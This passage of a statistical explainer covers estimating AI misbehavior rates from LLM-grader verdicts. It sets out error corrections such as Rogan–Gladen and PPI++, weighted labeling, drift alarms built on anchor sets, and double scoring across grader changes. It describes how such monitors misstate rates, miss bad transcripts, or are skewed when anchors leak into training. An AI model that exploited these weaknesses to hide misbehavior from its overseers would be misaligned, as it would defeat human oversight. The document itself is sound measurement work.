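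A higher rate on old transcripts can also mean that the new grader is worse. Suppose it detected no more misbehavior than the old one but had a specificity of 0.98. The measured rate for Release 1 would then be 5.20%, almost the same as the better grader's 5.25%, but the whole increase would come from false alarms. To tell the two cases apart, people would have to read a sample of the transcripts on which the old and new graders disagree.

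## Correcting measured rates with human labels

A developer that knows how often its grader errs can work backward from the measured rate to the true one. Solving the measured-rate formula for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. The numerator subtracts the rate that false alarms would produce if there were no misbehavior, and dividing by the denominator reverses the shrinkage that an imperfect grader causes.

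Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97 flags 3.87% of transcripts. Subtracting the 3-point floor leaves 0.87 points, and dividing by 0.87 (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) gives a true rate of 1.0%. In practice the developer has only estimates of the grader's error rates, which come from a *calibration set* of transcripts that both people and the grader have scored. With an estimated specificity of 0.98, the corrected rate would be 2.1%, and with 0.96 it would be an impossible −0.15%. An error in sensitivity changes the result much less. Using 0.80 instead of 0.90 raises the corrected rate only from 1.0% to 1.1%.

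### Why rare misbehavior takes so many labels

If people label m clean transcripts and the grader scores them too, the estimate of specificity has a 95% margin of error of about 1.96 × √(q₀(1 − q₀)/m). For a specificity near 0.97, a margin of one percentage point requires about 1,100 clean transcripts. With that margin, the corrected rate in the example could still be anywhere from zero to 2.1%. Reducing the margin to 0.2 points would require about 28,000 clean transcripts.

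Corrections based on few labels can produce impossible rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checks whether AI recommenders suggest items missing from a catalog. For one film catalog, the grader's specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

No correction can help if the grader flags nothing, because the formula then returns zero or less whatever the specificity. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports such a case among AI agents that handle transactions. Human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, and only their labels showed that there was a problem.

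### Intervals that include calibration error

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, add the uncertainty about the grader to the usual margin of error. For n graded transcripts and a calibration set with m₀ clean and m₁ bad ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

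The three terms in the brackets account for sampling the transcripts, estimating specificity and estimating sensitivity. Lee and colleagues add one correct and one incorrect verdict to each calibration count. Without that adjustment, the formula would treat a grader that made no mistakes on ten transcripts as perfect.

In the running example, suppose the developer grades 10,000 transcripts and has labels for 1,100 clean and 50 bad ones. The corrected rate is 1.0%, plus or minus 1.23 points, and uncertainty about specificity accounts for 87% of the variance. Grading an unlimited number of transcripts would only narrow the margin to 1.15 points. A conventional interval around the uncorrected rate would be 3.87%, plus or minus 0.4 points, which is much narrower but excludes the true rate.

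Lee and colleagues tested their interval in simulations with a grader that had a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Their interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time, as intended, while the conventional interval almost never did. They also estimated how often people preferred each of six chatbots to its rivals, using GPT-4.1 mini as the grader and human labels on a tenth of the comparisons. These intervals were reliable but 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

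The same formula shows how to divide a labeling budget between clean and bad transcripts. When the grader is fairly accurate, the interval is shortest if

m₀/m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √((1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁))

Since nobody knows q₀ and q₁ in advance, the method starts with a small pilot, perhaps ten transcripts of each kind, and uses the resulting estimates to divide the rest. In the example, the rule calls for almost 14 clean transcripts for each bad one. With 1,200 labels, that means 1,118 clean and 82 bad transcripts, and a margin of about 1.1 points if the number of graded transcripts is unlimited. An equal split would give 1.6 points. (The rule uses the measured rate as a stand-in for the true one. With the true rate of 1%, the best ratio would be about 56 to 1, though the margin would hardly change.)

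The difficulty is finding the bad transcripts. At a true rate of 1%, people would have to read about 8,200 randomly chosen transcripts to find 82 bad ones.

### When to skip the grader

A team that can have people label 1,100 transcripts could instead ignore the grader and report the share that those people found bad. At a true rate of 1%, this method has a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points, half that of the Rogan–Gladen correction with a calibration set of the same size.

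Lee and colleagues work out when the correction is better. With unlimited graded transcripts and a large random calibration set, it has the smaller variance if

θ(1 − θ) > [(1 − θ) q₀(1 − q₀) + θ q₁(1 − q₁)] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90, human labels alone are more precise at any true rate below 17%. If both are 0.99, that threshold falls to about 1%. With the example's sensitivity of 0.90 and true rate of 1%, specificity would have to be at least 0.993 for the grader to improve on human labels alone. None of the seven graders that Lee and colleagues tested on chatbot preferences met the condition for improving on human labels, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

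### Prediction-powered inference

A newer family of methods, *prediction-powered inference* (PPI), uses the grader's verdicts without estimating sensitivity or specificity. People label a random sample of the transcripts, and the grader scores every transcript. PPI then uses the grader's average error on the sample to correct its rate on the rest.

Suppose people label 1,000 transcripts and find 12 bad ones, a rate of 1.2%. The grader flags 45 of the same transcripts, 11 of them bad and 34 clean, so its rate is 3.3 points too high on this sample. On another 50,000 transcripts, it flags 3.87%. Subtracting 3.3 points gives an estimated true rate of 0.57%.

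This version depends heavily on the grader, and a poor grader can make the estimate worse than the human labels alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solved the problem with an adjustable weight, λ:

θ = (human rate on the labeled sample) + λ × (grader's rate on the rest − grader's rate on the labeled sample)

The estimate starts from the 1.2% that people found. The grader flagged 4.5% of the labeled sample but only 3.87% of the rest, so the labeled sample probably contained slightly more misbehavior than usual, and the estimate should come down a little. The weight determines how far. If λ is 0, the method ignores the grader, and if λ is 1, it is the same as ordinary PPI. The most precise choice is

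λ = Cov(Y, Ŷ) / [(1 + m/n) × Var(Ŷ)]

where Y is the human verdict (1 for bad, 0 for clean), Ŷ is the grader's verdict, m is the number of labeled transcripts and n is the number of others. The covariance is high when the grader and the human raters flag the same transcripts. Here λ is about 0.27, and the estimate is 1.2% − 0.27 × 0.63 points, or 1.03%.

With large samples, PPI++ is at least as precise as human labels alone. If the grader's verdicts are useless, λ is close to zero and the method relies almost entirely on the human labels. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that ordinary PPI is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction for any imperfect grader that does better than chance, provided the calibration set is a random sample. The table uses their variance formulas to give the 95% margin of error, in percentage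 points, for 1,100 random labels, unlimited graded transcripts, a true rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 0.90.

| Method | Specificity 0.97 | Specificity 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.17 | 0.29 |
| PPI | 1.02 | 0.26 |
| PPI++ | 0.53 | 0.26 |

These margins are approximate, because 1,100 random transcripts would contain only about 11 bad ones. Still, they show how much a grader's value depends on its specificity. Using the grader with PPI++ is worth about 280 extra human labels at a specificity of 0.97 and more than 4,000 at 0.999.

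Chen and colleagues also compared the methods on real votes comparing pairs of chatbots, with 41 to 50 human labels for each pair. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 percentage points wide, so they ruled out almost nothing. The PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30 points wide and contained the true value about as often as they should. However, the chatbots were evenly matched and the graders were weak, and the paper's simulations cover only true rates from 10% to 90%.

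Another option for small calibration sets is to estimate the true rate, sensitivity and false-alarm rate together, keeping the last two within ranges that the human labels support. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*. It introduces some bias but reduces random error. In their tests, it cut the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods, and by up to about 30% when they treated transcripts separately according to the grader's confidence.

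PPI, unlike the Rogan–Gladen correction, can give the wrong rate when the share of bad transcripts in the calibration set differs from the share in the data being measured. Suppose the developer builds a calibration set in which half the transcripts are bad, to learn more about sensitivity. On that set the grader misses more bad transcripts than it wrongly flags clean ones, so its rate is 3.5 points too low. PPI would add those 3.5 points to the measured rate of 3.87% and report 7.4% instead of the correct 1%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would still return 1.0%, because it uses only sensitivity and specificity from the calibration set, and the share of bad transcripts doesn't affect either. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction for this reason, despite its wider intervals.

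### Labeling flagged transcripts first

Random sampling wastes most of the labels when misbehavior is rare. At a true rate of 0.1%, a random sample of 1,000 transcripts has a 37% chance of containing no bad ones. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that direct sampling with the paper's budget of about 1,000 labels found no failures for most targets.

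The remedy is to label suspicious transcripts at a higher rate than the rest, then weight each label to correct for the uneven sampling. In the running example, a grader scores 10,000 transcripts and flags 387, of which 90 are truly bad. It misses 10 bad ones among the 9,613 it doesn't flag. With 1,100 labels, people could read all 387 flagged transcripts and a random 713 of the others.

Suppose they find the 90 bad transcripts among the flagged ones and one more among the 713 unflagged ones. The raw share is 91 out of 1,100, or 8.3%, which is far too high because flagged transcripts are overrepresented in the sample. Each of the 713 represents about 13.5 unflagged transcripts, so the one bad transcript among them counts as 13.5. The weighted total is 103.5 bad transcripts out of 10,000, or 1.04%.

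The margin of error for these 10,000 transcripts is roughly 0.2 percentage points, compared with almost 0.6 for a simple random sample of 1,100. But the estimate now depends heavily on how many missed cases people find among the 713. If they found none, the total would be 0.90%, and the transcripts they had not read could still include as many as 40 bad ones. A team that labeled only the flagged transcripts could measure the grader's precision but could not estimate how many bad transcripts it missed.

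The weights matter just as much for estimating the grader's errors. In this example, the grader had flagged 297 of the transcripts that people labeled clean and left 712 unflagged. Without weights, its specificity appears to be 0.71. Counting each unflagged transcript 13.5 times raises it to 0.97. The Rogan–Gladen correction still works if the calibration set has too many bad transcripts, but not if it has too many flagged ones, because choosing transcripts by the grader's verdict distorts both error rates.

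*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar design that Pinterest uses every day to estimate how often its users see content that breaks its rules. An older safety model gives each item a risk score, and the chance of selecting an item rises with its score and its number of views. A small constant in the formula gives even items with very low scores some chance of selection. Pinterest then uses a language model to label the selected items, and divides each item's contribution to the estimate by its selection probability.

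At the same labeling budget, this produced samples with 6 to 11 times as many violations as selection by views alone. But favoring high-risk items too strongly can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation, weighting by the risk score narrowed the interval by about 46%, but weighting by the fourth power of the score made it nearly three times as wide as weighting by the score itself, because a few low-risk items with very large weights can then dominate the result.

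Pinterest has people check a subsample of its labels, drawn with the same selection probabilities so that the error rates reflect what users see. It reports the uncorrected rate by default and, as a rule of thumb, applies the Rogan–Gladen correction once the false-alarm rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate. A grader with a specificity of 0.97 has a false-alarm rate of 3%, so under this rule it would need correction at any measured rate below 30%, a range that includes most misbehavior rates.

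### One calibration set for two models

Human labels are expensive, so a developer may want to measure its grader's errors once and apply the same correction to every later release. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how reusing the correction can make comparisons between releases worse than they would be with no correction.

Suppose the true rate of misbehavior falls from 2% in an old model to 1% in a new one. The grader's sensitivity is 0.90 on both, but its specificity is 0.99 on the old model's transcripts and 0.97 on the new model's. Specificity could be lower because, for instance, the new model discusses its own mistakes more openly and the grader wrongly flags some of this as misbehavior.

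| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Measured rate | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| Corrected with the old model's calibration | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| Corrected with each model's own calibration | 2.0% | 1.0% |

Misbehavior has halved, but the developer that reuses its old calibration set reports a rise from 2% to 3.2%. The correction has increased the apparent rise from 1.1 points to 1.2 and made it look more credible, because the rates have been statistically adjusted.

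The algebra shows why. Let J stand for q₀ + q₁ − 1, a common summary of a test's quality known as Youden's J. If both models share one calibration set, the false-alarm floor cancels when the developer subtracts one corrected rate from the other:

corrected difference = (p_new − p_old) / J

The shared correction therefore only stretches the raw difference. For any grader that does better than chance, it cannot turn an apparent rise into a fall, however many labels went into it. Fiedler gives the error that sharing introduces into the new model's rate as

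bias = [θ_new × (J_new − J_old) − (q₀,new − q₀,old)] / J_old

In the example, this is (0.01 × (−0.02) + 0.02) / 0.89, or 2.2 percentage points. Almost all of it comes from the change in specificity.

If the labeled transcripts come from the old model and the developer wants the rate for the new one, the PPI++ estimate is unbiased only when λ is 1/J and the grader's error rates are the same for both models. With that λ, the formula becomes the Rogan–Gladen correction.

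Fiedler measured the effect in simulations of two models whose accuracy differed by 5 percentage points. He held J at 0.3 for one model and raised it in steps from 0.3 to 0.6 for the other. The bias from sharing a calibration set grew with the gap in J. At the largest gap, the shared correction was further from the truth than the uncorrected comparison, and its intervals contained the true difference less often. PPI++ with labels from each model stayed fairly accurate throughout.

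A test on real answers gave more extreme results. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, and two graders judged whether the written reasoning led to the correct answer. The answer key gives the true difference in accuracy. The shared correction used calibration labels only from Qwen's answers. PPI++ used the same total number of labels, split between the two models, and the separate Rogan–Gladen corrections used twice as many. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

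| Subject and grader | True | Uncorrected | Shared Rogan–Gladen | Separate Rogan–Gladen | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
| Math, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 | +13.7 |

In biology, Gemma was more accurate than Qwen, but the shared correction put it 22 to 33 points behind, with 95% intervals that excluded zero. Both graders were much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Mistral Large's J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers, barely better than guessing, and 0.38 on Qwen's. Separate Rogan–Gladen corrections for each model avoided a statistically significant wrong result, but their intervals were about 100 points wide. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead. With graders this weak,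 PPI++ relies mostly on the human labels, and the questions in the labeled sample probably happened to favor Gemma.

The math results are more worrying for developers because the obvious check for whether sharing is safe would have missed the problem. That check is to estimate J for each model and see whether the difference could be zero. The difference could be zero for both graders in math, yet the shared correction reported a clear deficit for Gemma when the two models were practically tied. Fiedler therefore treats a large difference in J as a reason to reject sharing, but does not treat a small one as proof that sharing is safe.

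Such a check also requires much of the labeling that the developer was trying to avoid. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in specificity from 0.99 to 0.97, the developer would need about 760 labeled clean transcripts from each model. By then it would have most of the labels it needs to correct the new model's rate separately.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) makes a similar assumption when it uses the Rogan–Gladen correction to estimate how often two reviewers of a scientific paper raise similar points. Its calibration set included no pairs of human reviewers, so it assumes that the grader's error rates are the same for those pairs, and calls this "a plausible but untested assumption". Its intervals account for the limited number of labels, by redrawing the reviewed papers and both error rates 10,000 times, but not for the possibility that the error rates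 differ for human pairs.

### New graders and new target models

Changing the grader is the easier case, because the human labels remain valid. A developer with labeled transcripts from the target model can run the new grader on them, estimate its error rates and correct the new measured rate without any new human labeling. In the running example, switching to an equally sensitive grader with a specificity of 0.999 lowers the measured rate from 3.87% to 1.0%. Correcting each measured rate with that grader's own error rates gives a true rate of 1.0% in both cases, so the drop came from the change of grader and not from an improvement in the model.

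Correcting measured rates with human labels makes scores from different graders comparable if there are enough labeled transcripts to estimate the graders' errors precisely. Those transcripts must also be representative of the ones in the measurement, or the developer must know the weights that make them so. The human standard must stay the same too, since a new group of raters or a new rubric could change the true rate itself.

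A new target model needs new human labels even if the grader stays the same, because the grader's error rates can differ between target models, as they did for Gemini and Grok in Afrasyab's study. Error rates may differ less between releases from the same developer, but confirming that requires labels on the new release.

With 1,100 random labels for each release, PPI++ would estimate the fall from 2% to 1% as 1.0 percentage point, plus or minus about 0.75, which is just enough to show that misbehavior declined. Detecting a fall from 0.2% to 0.1% equally clearly without a grader would take about 20,000 random labels per release. Weighted sampling and a grader with very high specificity could reduce that number considerably, but people would still have to read a sample of the transcripts that the grader passed.

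## How to detect a grader change and join old scores to new ones

A developer can correct for a grader change only if it knows about it. When the grader runs on another company's servers, that company may alter it without telling anyone. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, documented a case involving Perspective API, a free service that scores text for toxicity. In February 2023 they re-scored about 99,000 prompts that the service had first scored before September 2020. The number it rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676.

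The changes also affected HELM, a public benchmark that had collected toxicity scores for 37 language models. Pozzobon and colleagues re-scored the models' stored outputs when the benchmark was about six months old. Thirteen models got a different score, which led to 24 changes in the ranking, and one OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd. They recommend that maintainers of such benchmarks keep a control set of texts and re-score it whenever they add a model. If the control scores have changed, the maintainers should re-score every earlier model and mark any they cannot re-score as outdated.

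### An alarm for a changed grader

In *Who Drifted*, Yitao Li turns the control set into a continuous alarm for teams that have a language model grade their product's answers every day. When the average score falls, either the product has become worse or the grader has become stricter, and the team cannot tell which from the scores alone.

Before monitoring starts, the team sets aside an *anchor set*, a fixed collection of answers that people have scored. The current grader re-scores one random anchor at a regular interval, which was every fifth item in Li's main experiments. The anchors and their human labels never change, so a lasting shift in the scores the grader gives them can come only from a change in the grader.

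For each re-scored anchor, a program calculates the gap between the grader's score and the human score, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

g = (grader's score − human score + 1) / 2

A value of 0.5 means they agree. The program compares g with g₀, the original grader's average gap over the whole anchor set, so a grader that was always somewhat too generous triggers an alarm only if it becomes more or less generous.

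The program accumulates evidence by betting that the grader has changed. It starts with one unit of imaginary money and, after each anchor, multiplies its money by

1 + λ(g − g₀)

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen using earlier anchors only. This bet makes money if the grader has become more lenient. A second bet with the sign reversed makes money if it has become stricter. If the grader has not changed, g equals g₀ on average, so the multiplier is 1 on average and the game is fair. By a result called Ville's inequality, a fair game that starts with 1 unit has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. Li runs ten such bets, two for each of five quality dimensions, and sounds the alarm when any of them reaches 100. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 10%, however long the monitoring lasts and however often the team looks.

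If a new grader scores everything 0.10 higher, g rises by 0.05. With λ fixed at 1, each anchor then multiplies the money by 1.05, and the alarm sounds after 95 anchors. A shift half as large would take 187 anchors. These counts only show how the waiting time depends on the size of the shift, because real gaps vary between anchors and Li's program adjusts λ as it goes.

A separate betting process watches for a fall in the scores of the product itself. Li's rule combines the two alarms into one of three verdicts:

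- "None" means that neither alarm has sounded.
- "Grader" (Li's word is "judge") means that the anchor alarm sounded alone, before the product alarm, or within a set waiting period after it.
- "System" means that the product alarm sounded and the anchor alarm did not follow within the waiting period.

Under this rule, the team attributes the alarms to a grader change when both go off close together, because a changed grader makes the product's scores unreliable. If the product gets worse at the same time, the team will not discover the decline until it has dealt with the grader.

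### What the alarm caught

Li tested the method on HelpSteer2, a collection of chatbot answers with human ratings. Each run was a stream of 1,200 answers, and the grader changed after the first 300. In one experiment, the grader switched from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised most scores slightly, by at most 0.07. With 200 anchors, the rule returned "grader" in all 60 runs, typically about 500 answers after the change. A comparison elsewhere in the paper lists 97% for the method, probably because two alarms came before the change. With only 50 anchors, re-scored every twentieth answer, the rule detected the change in 4 of the 60 runs.

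The new grader in this experiment was more lenient, and the product alarm reacts only to falling scores, so the experiment could not show whether the rule misclassifies a grader change as a product decline. Li therefore also gave the original grader a stricter prompt, which lowered scores by up to 0.15. The product also declined in half of the 120 runs. With a waiting period of 50 answers, the rule wrongly reported a product decline instead of a grader change in 29 runs. Extending the period to 300 answers reduced these errors to 10, and the rule correctly identified the grader change in the other 110 runs.

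Many teams run a z-test, a standard check for a difference in averages, on the most recent scores each time a new one arrives. Each test at the 5% level adds another chance of a false alarm. On streams where nothing had changed, the repeated tests raised a false alarm 75% of the time, compared with 3% for Li's anchor alarm.

Li repeated everything on human-rated summaries of online posts with the same settings. The change of Gemini version was harder to detect there, and the rule caught it in 50 of 60 runs. The stricter prompt lowered scores more than it had on the chatbot answers, so the anchor alarm sounded sooner, and with the longest waiting period the rule was right in all 120 runs. Repeated z-tests raised false alarms on 67% of unchanged streams.

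All these scores measure qualities that vary from answer to answer, such as helpfulness and accuracy. But misbehavior scores are mostly at the bottom of the scale, so randomly chosen anchors would provide much less information about the grader.

### How many anchors a release check needs

A developer that publishes a misbehavior rate every few months can re-score the whole anchor set just before each measurement and compare the results with the previous ones, transcript by transcript. It does not need to monitor the grader continuously. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested such a check on 977 Brazilian school essays. Twelve models, including five pairs of older and newer models, graded the essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Within the pairs, the newer model's average differed from the older one's by +45, −133, −19, +125 and −71 points, so newer graders were not consistently stricter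 or more lenient.

Re-scoring 20 essays detected each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift required about 100 essays. Checking whether the grader still agreed with people was less efficient. With 20 essays, that check detected the 133-point shift 77% of the time, and it did not show whether the new grader was stricter or more lenient.

Detecting a grader change takes more anchors for rare misbehavior than for essay grading. If the true rate is 1%, a fall in specificity from 0.99 to 0.97 would roughly double the measured rate but add only about two flags on 100 clean anchors. If the new grader also kept all the old one's flags, a McNemar test would need at least six extra flags to reach significance at the 5% level. With 300 clean anchors, the expected number is six, so the test would still miss the change almost half the time. Comparing scores instead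 of flags can help if the new grader also raises scores that stay below the threshold.

### Scoring the same transcripts twice

A developer that knows its grader has changed, or has decided to change it, can join the old scores to the new ones by *double scoring*. Both graders score the same stored transcripts, and the average difference between their scores is an estimate of how much the new grader shifts the results.

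In the following hypothetical case, a developer released three models, A, B and C, and changed its grader after B. The numbers are average misbehavior scores on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Model | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | – |
| B | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| C | – | 1.8 |

The new grader scores B's transcripts 0.5 points higher than the old one did. Subtracting 0.5 from C's published score of 1.8 puts it at 1.3 on the old scale. C is then the best behaved of the three, with a score 0.7 points below A's. A chart of the scores published at each release (2.0 for A, 1.6 for B and 1.8 for C) would instead show misbehavior falling by only 0.2 points from A to C and rising from B to C.

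The same result comes from adding up two comparisons that each use one grader:

change from A to C = (B − A, old grader) + (C − B, new grader) = −0.4 − 0.3 = −0.7

B needs scores from both graders because only those scores connect the two columns. System cards in which the developer re-tests an older model beside the new one provide a similar link. But if the developer stages new conversations for the older model, the difference between its old and new scores reflects both the change of grader and the change of conversations.

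The calculation assumes that the new grader scored C exactly 0.5 points higher than the old one would have, the same shift as for B. The shift may instead be proportional. The old grader's score for B is 76% of the new one's, so its score for C would be about 1.4 (76% of 1.8). The two assumptions give similar answers here because B and C have similar scores. A larger problem is that the new grader may react to something common in B's transcripts but rare in C's. If the shift on C were only 0.1, the old grader would have given C a 1.7, slightly worse than B.

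A developer can check this assumption by scoring C with the old grader too, while that grader is still available. If the grader is commercial, the developer has to do this before the provider retires it. If the shifts on B and C are about equal, a single correction is reasonable for models like B and C. If the shifts differ, the developer can still compare A, B and C on the old grader's scale, but it should not assume that either shift applies to the next release.

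For misbehavior rates, the type of shift depends on what changed in the grader. If each grader has the same sensitivity and specificity on every target model, and J is again sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, the two measured rates are related by

p_new = (1 − q₀,new) + (J_new / J_old) × [p_old − (1 − q₀,old)]

If sensitivity stays at 0.90 while specificity improves from 0.97 to 0.999, the measured rates of models with true rates of 1% and 2% both fall by 2.8 to 2.9 percentage points, so subtracting a constant works well. If specificity stays at 0.999 while sensitivity rises from 0.60 to 0.90, J rises by half, and measured rates rise roughly in proportion. Distinguishing the two cases requires double scoring at least two models with clearly different rates.

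### When one correction does not fit

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested whether a score shift measured on anchors holds for other items. Older and newer versions of three open-weight models scored the same 348 machine-learning research proposals, 48 of which served as anchors. The three upgrades caused different problems.

When the grader changed from Qwen 3.5 to Qwen 3.6, a single correction was nearly right for the average score. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient by 0.31 standard deviations on the anchors and by 0.33 on a separate pool of 220 proposals.

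Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors but by only 0.11 on the pool. The pool figure averages opposite shifts, since Gemma 4 was stricter by 0.80 on proposals that human reviewers had rated weak and more lenient by 0.43 on those they had rated strong. If a misbehavior grader changed in this way, a correction that suits a badly behaved release could have the wrong sign for a well-behaved one.

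Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals outside the anchor set the same score. Its written comments were still specific to each proposal, and when asked to list defects, it found more in the flawed anchors than in the clean ones. But its scores hardly distinguished good proposals from bad, and a correction cannot recover differences that are missing from the new scores.

Zhang and Yang propose checking for these problems with about 200 grading calls on anchors before a new grader goes into use. They advise against using the grader if more than half its scores are the same or if it barely separates clean items from flawed ones. If the two versions' rankings agree less with each other than each version agrees with itself on a second run, they advise re-scoring everything or keeping the old grader. If the rankings agree well enough but more than 10% of items cross the decision threshold,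 they advise a correction based on the anchors. Almost any misbehavior grader would fail the check for identical scores on ordinary transcripts, since most of those deserve the lowest score, so that check makes sense only on a set with many bad transcripts.

Some disagreement between rankings is ordinary noise, and without the second run an evaluator would attribute it to the upgrade. When the same version of Qwen or Gemma scored the pool twice, its two rankings had a correlation between 0.68 and 0.82. Between versions, the correlation was 0.61 for Qwen and 0.51 for Gemma.

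The proposed check detected a shift between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 but underestimated its size. GPT-5.5 was stricter by 0.45 standard deviations on the anchors and by 0.73 on the larger pool, so subtracting the anchor estimate would have left a spurious change of 0.28. The anchors were a constructed mix of clean, flawed and natural examples, and there was no reason to expect their average shift to match the pool's. A developer can avoid this error by using anchors to detect a change and a random sample of stored transcripts to estimate its size.

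A correction that fixes the average still leaves individual scores far apart. In the Qwen and Gemma comparisons, the best straight-line conversion explained less than 8% of the item-to-item variation in the difference between the two versions' scores. A developer that converts old scores one by one and then counts how many reach the threshold could therefore get the wrong misbehavior rate, even with the correct average. It is safer to double score and compare the rates directly.

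Testing whether a correction is constant across target models takes more models than most developers have. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examines a different kind of break, in which the research group METR revised its test of how long a task AI models can complete. Seven models had results on both versions. On a logarithmic scale, the new results rose 1.21 times as fast as the old ones (confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39), so a doubling on the old test corresponded to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. A constant correction would have given a slope of 1. With seven models, a departure from that slope can be reliably detected only if it is about 25% or more, and Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure would take about 31 models. Fewer would be needed if they were chosen to span the whole range of scores.

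### How errors build up

Each time the grader changes, the developer adds another estimated shift to the series. If it scores 400 sessions with both the old and new graders at each change, and the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 1 point, the margin of error for each shift is about 0.10 points. Independent errors partly cancel, so the margin of error for the total shift grows with the square root of the number of changes. If the estimates are biased in the same direction every time, the total bias grows in proportion to the number of changes. The table assumes that the double-scored sessions understate every shift by 0.05 points.

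| Grader changes | Random error | Accumulated bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.10 | 0.05 |
| 4 | ±0.20 | 0.20 |
| 9 | ±0.30 | 0.45 |

Scoring more sessions with both the old and new graders reduces the random error but not the bias. In the earlier table from Anthropic's 2026 measurements, three tests in five months used three different sets of graders. At that rate, a series could accumulate nine changes within a few years.

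Educational testing has dealt with this problem for decades. The OECD runs the PISA tests of 15-year-olds and reports how countries' scores change between rounds. Successive tests share some questions, and the results are comparable only if those questions keep their measurement properties. When PISA moved to computers and changed its scoring methods in 2015, the OECD left past results unchanged and added the uncertainty from the changes, called link error, to its tests of whether a trend was significant. Robitzsch and Lüdtke, in *An Examination of the Linking Error Currently Used in PISA*, likewise include both sampling error and link error in a trend's uncertainty.

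Misbehavior trends should also allow for link error, the uncertainty in the correction for a change of grader. Suppose two releases each have an average score with a margin of error of 0.05 points, and the newer one scores 0.10 lower after the correction. If the developer ignores link error, the difference has a margin of error of 0.07, so the fall looks significant. Including a margin of 0.10 for link error widens the total to 0.12, so the fall could be due to chance.

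This calculation treats the errors as independent, which is only approximately true. In the example with A, B and C, B's transcripts determine both B's published score and the size of the shift, so an unusual batch would affect both. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) presents a method that addresses this problem for banks of test questions, and states that treating link error as independent of the other errors misstates the uncertainty of later comparisons. The developer can account for the dependence by randomly resampling the transcripts many times and repeating the whole calculation, including the estimate of the shift, for each resample.

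A developer can also avoid long chains. If it has kept the transcripts from every release, it can score them all with its newest grader, which gives a series with no links. Ten releases with 4,100 sessions each would require 41,000 gradings. Alternatively, it can score every release with one open-weight grader as well as the current grader. This gives a second series with no links, though it has the limits of an unchanged grader. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, makes a related recommendation for long-running panels with fixed versions.

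### What belongs in an anchor set

An anchor set for misbehavior needs many more bad transcripts than a random sample would contain, and they should cover each type of misbehavior in the rubric. It also needs clean transcripts that a grader could easily mistake for bad ones, such as a model openly correcting its own error. The set should also include transcripts near the threshold, each rated by several people, because people disagree about these most.

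The set has to include transcripts from recent models. A new grader might score transcripts from 2024 just as the old one did and still differ from it on the longer, more complex sessions of 2026. The developer can add a batch of newly labeled transcripts with each release while keeping the old ones. When it compares two graders, it should use only transcripts that both have scored, because otherwise a change in the set could look like a change in the grader.

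The anchors must also stay out of training data. If a new grader was trained on the anchors and their human labels, it may reproduce those labels without being any better at judging other transcripts. The risk is greatest for developers that train their own graders, but anyone who uses a commercial grader sends the anchor transcripts to its provider at every check.

Exposure is hard to measure. Zhang and Yang found that Qwen 3.6 could identify 29% of the research proposals, compared with 12% for Qwen 3.5. The two versions' scores also differed more on recognized proposals, but those proposals were older and better than the rest, so recognition may not have been the cause. Sunkavalli gave graders the opening of an essay and checked whether they could continue it word for word. None of the graders showed signs of memorization, but Sunkavalli calls the test weak.

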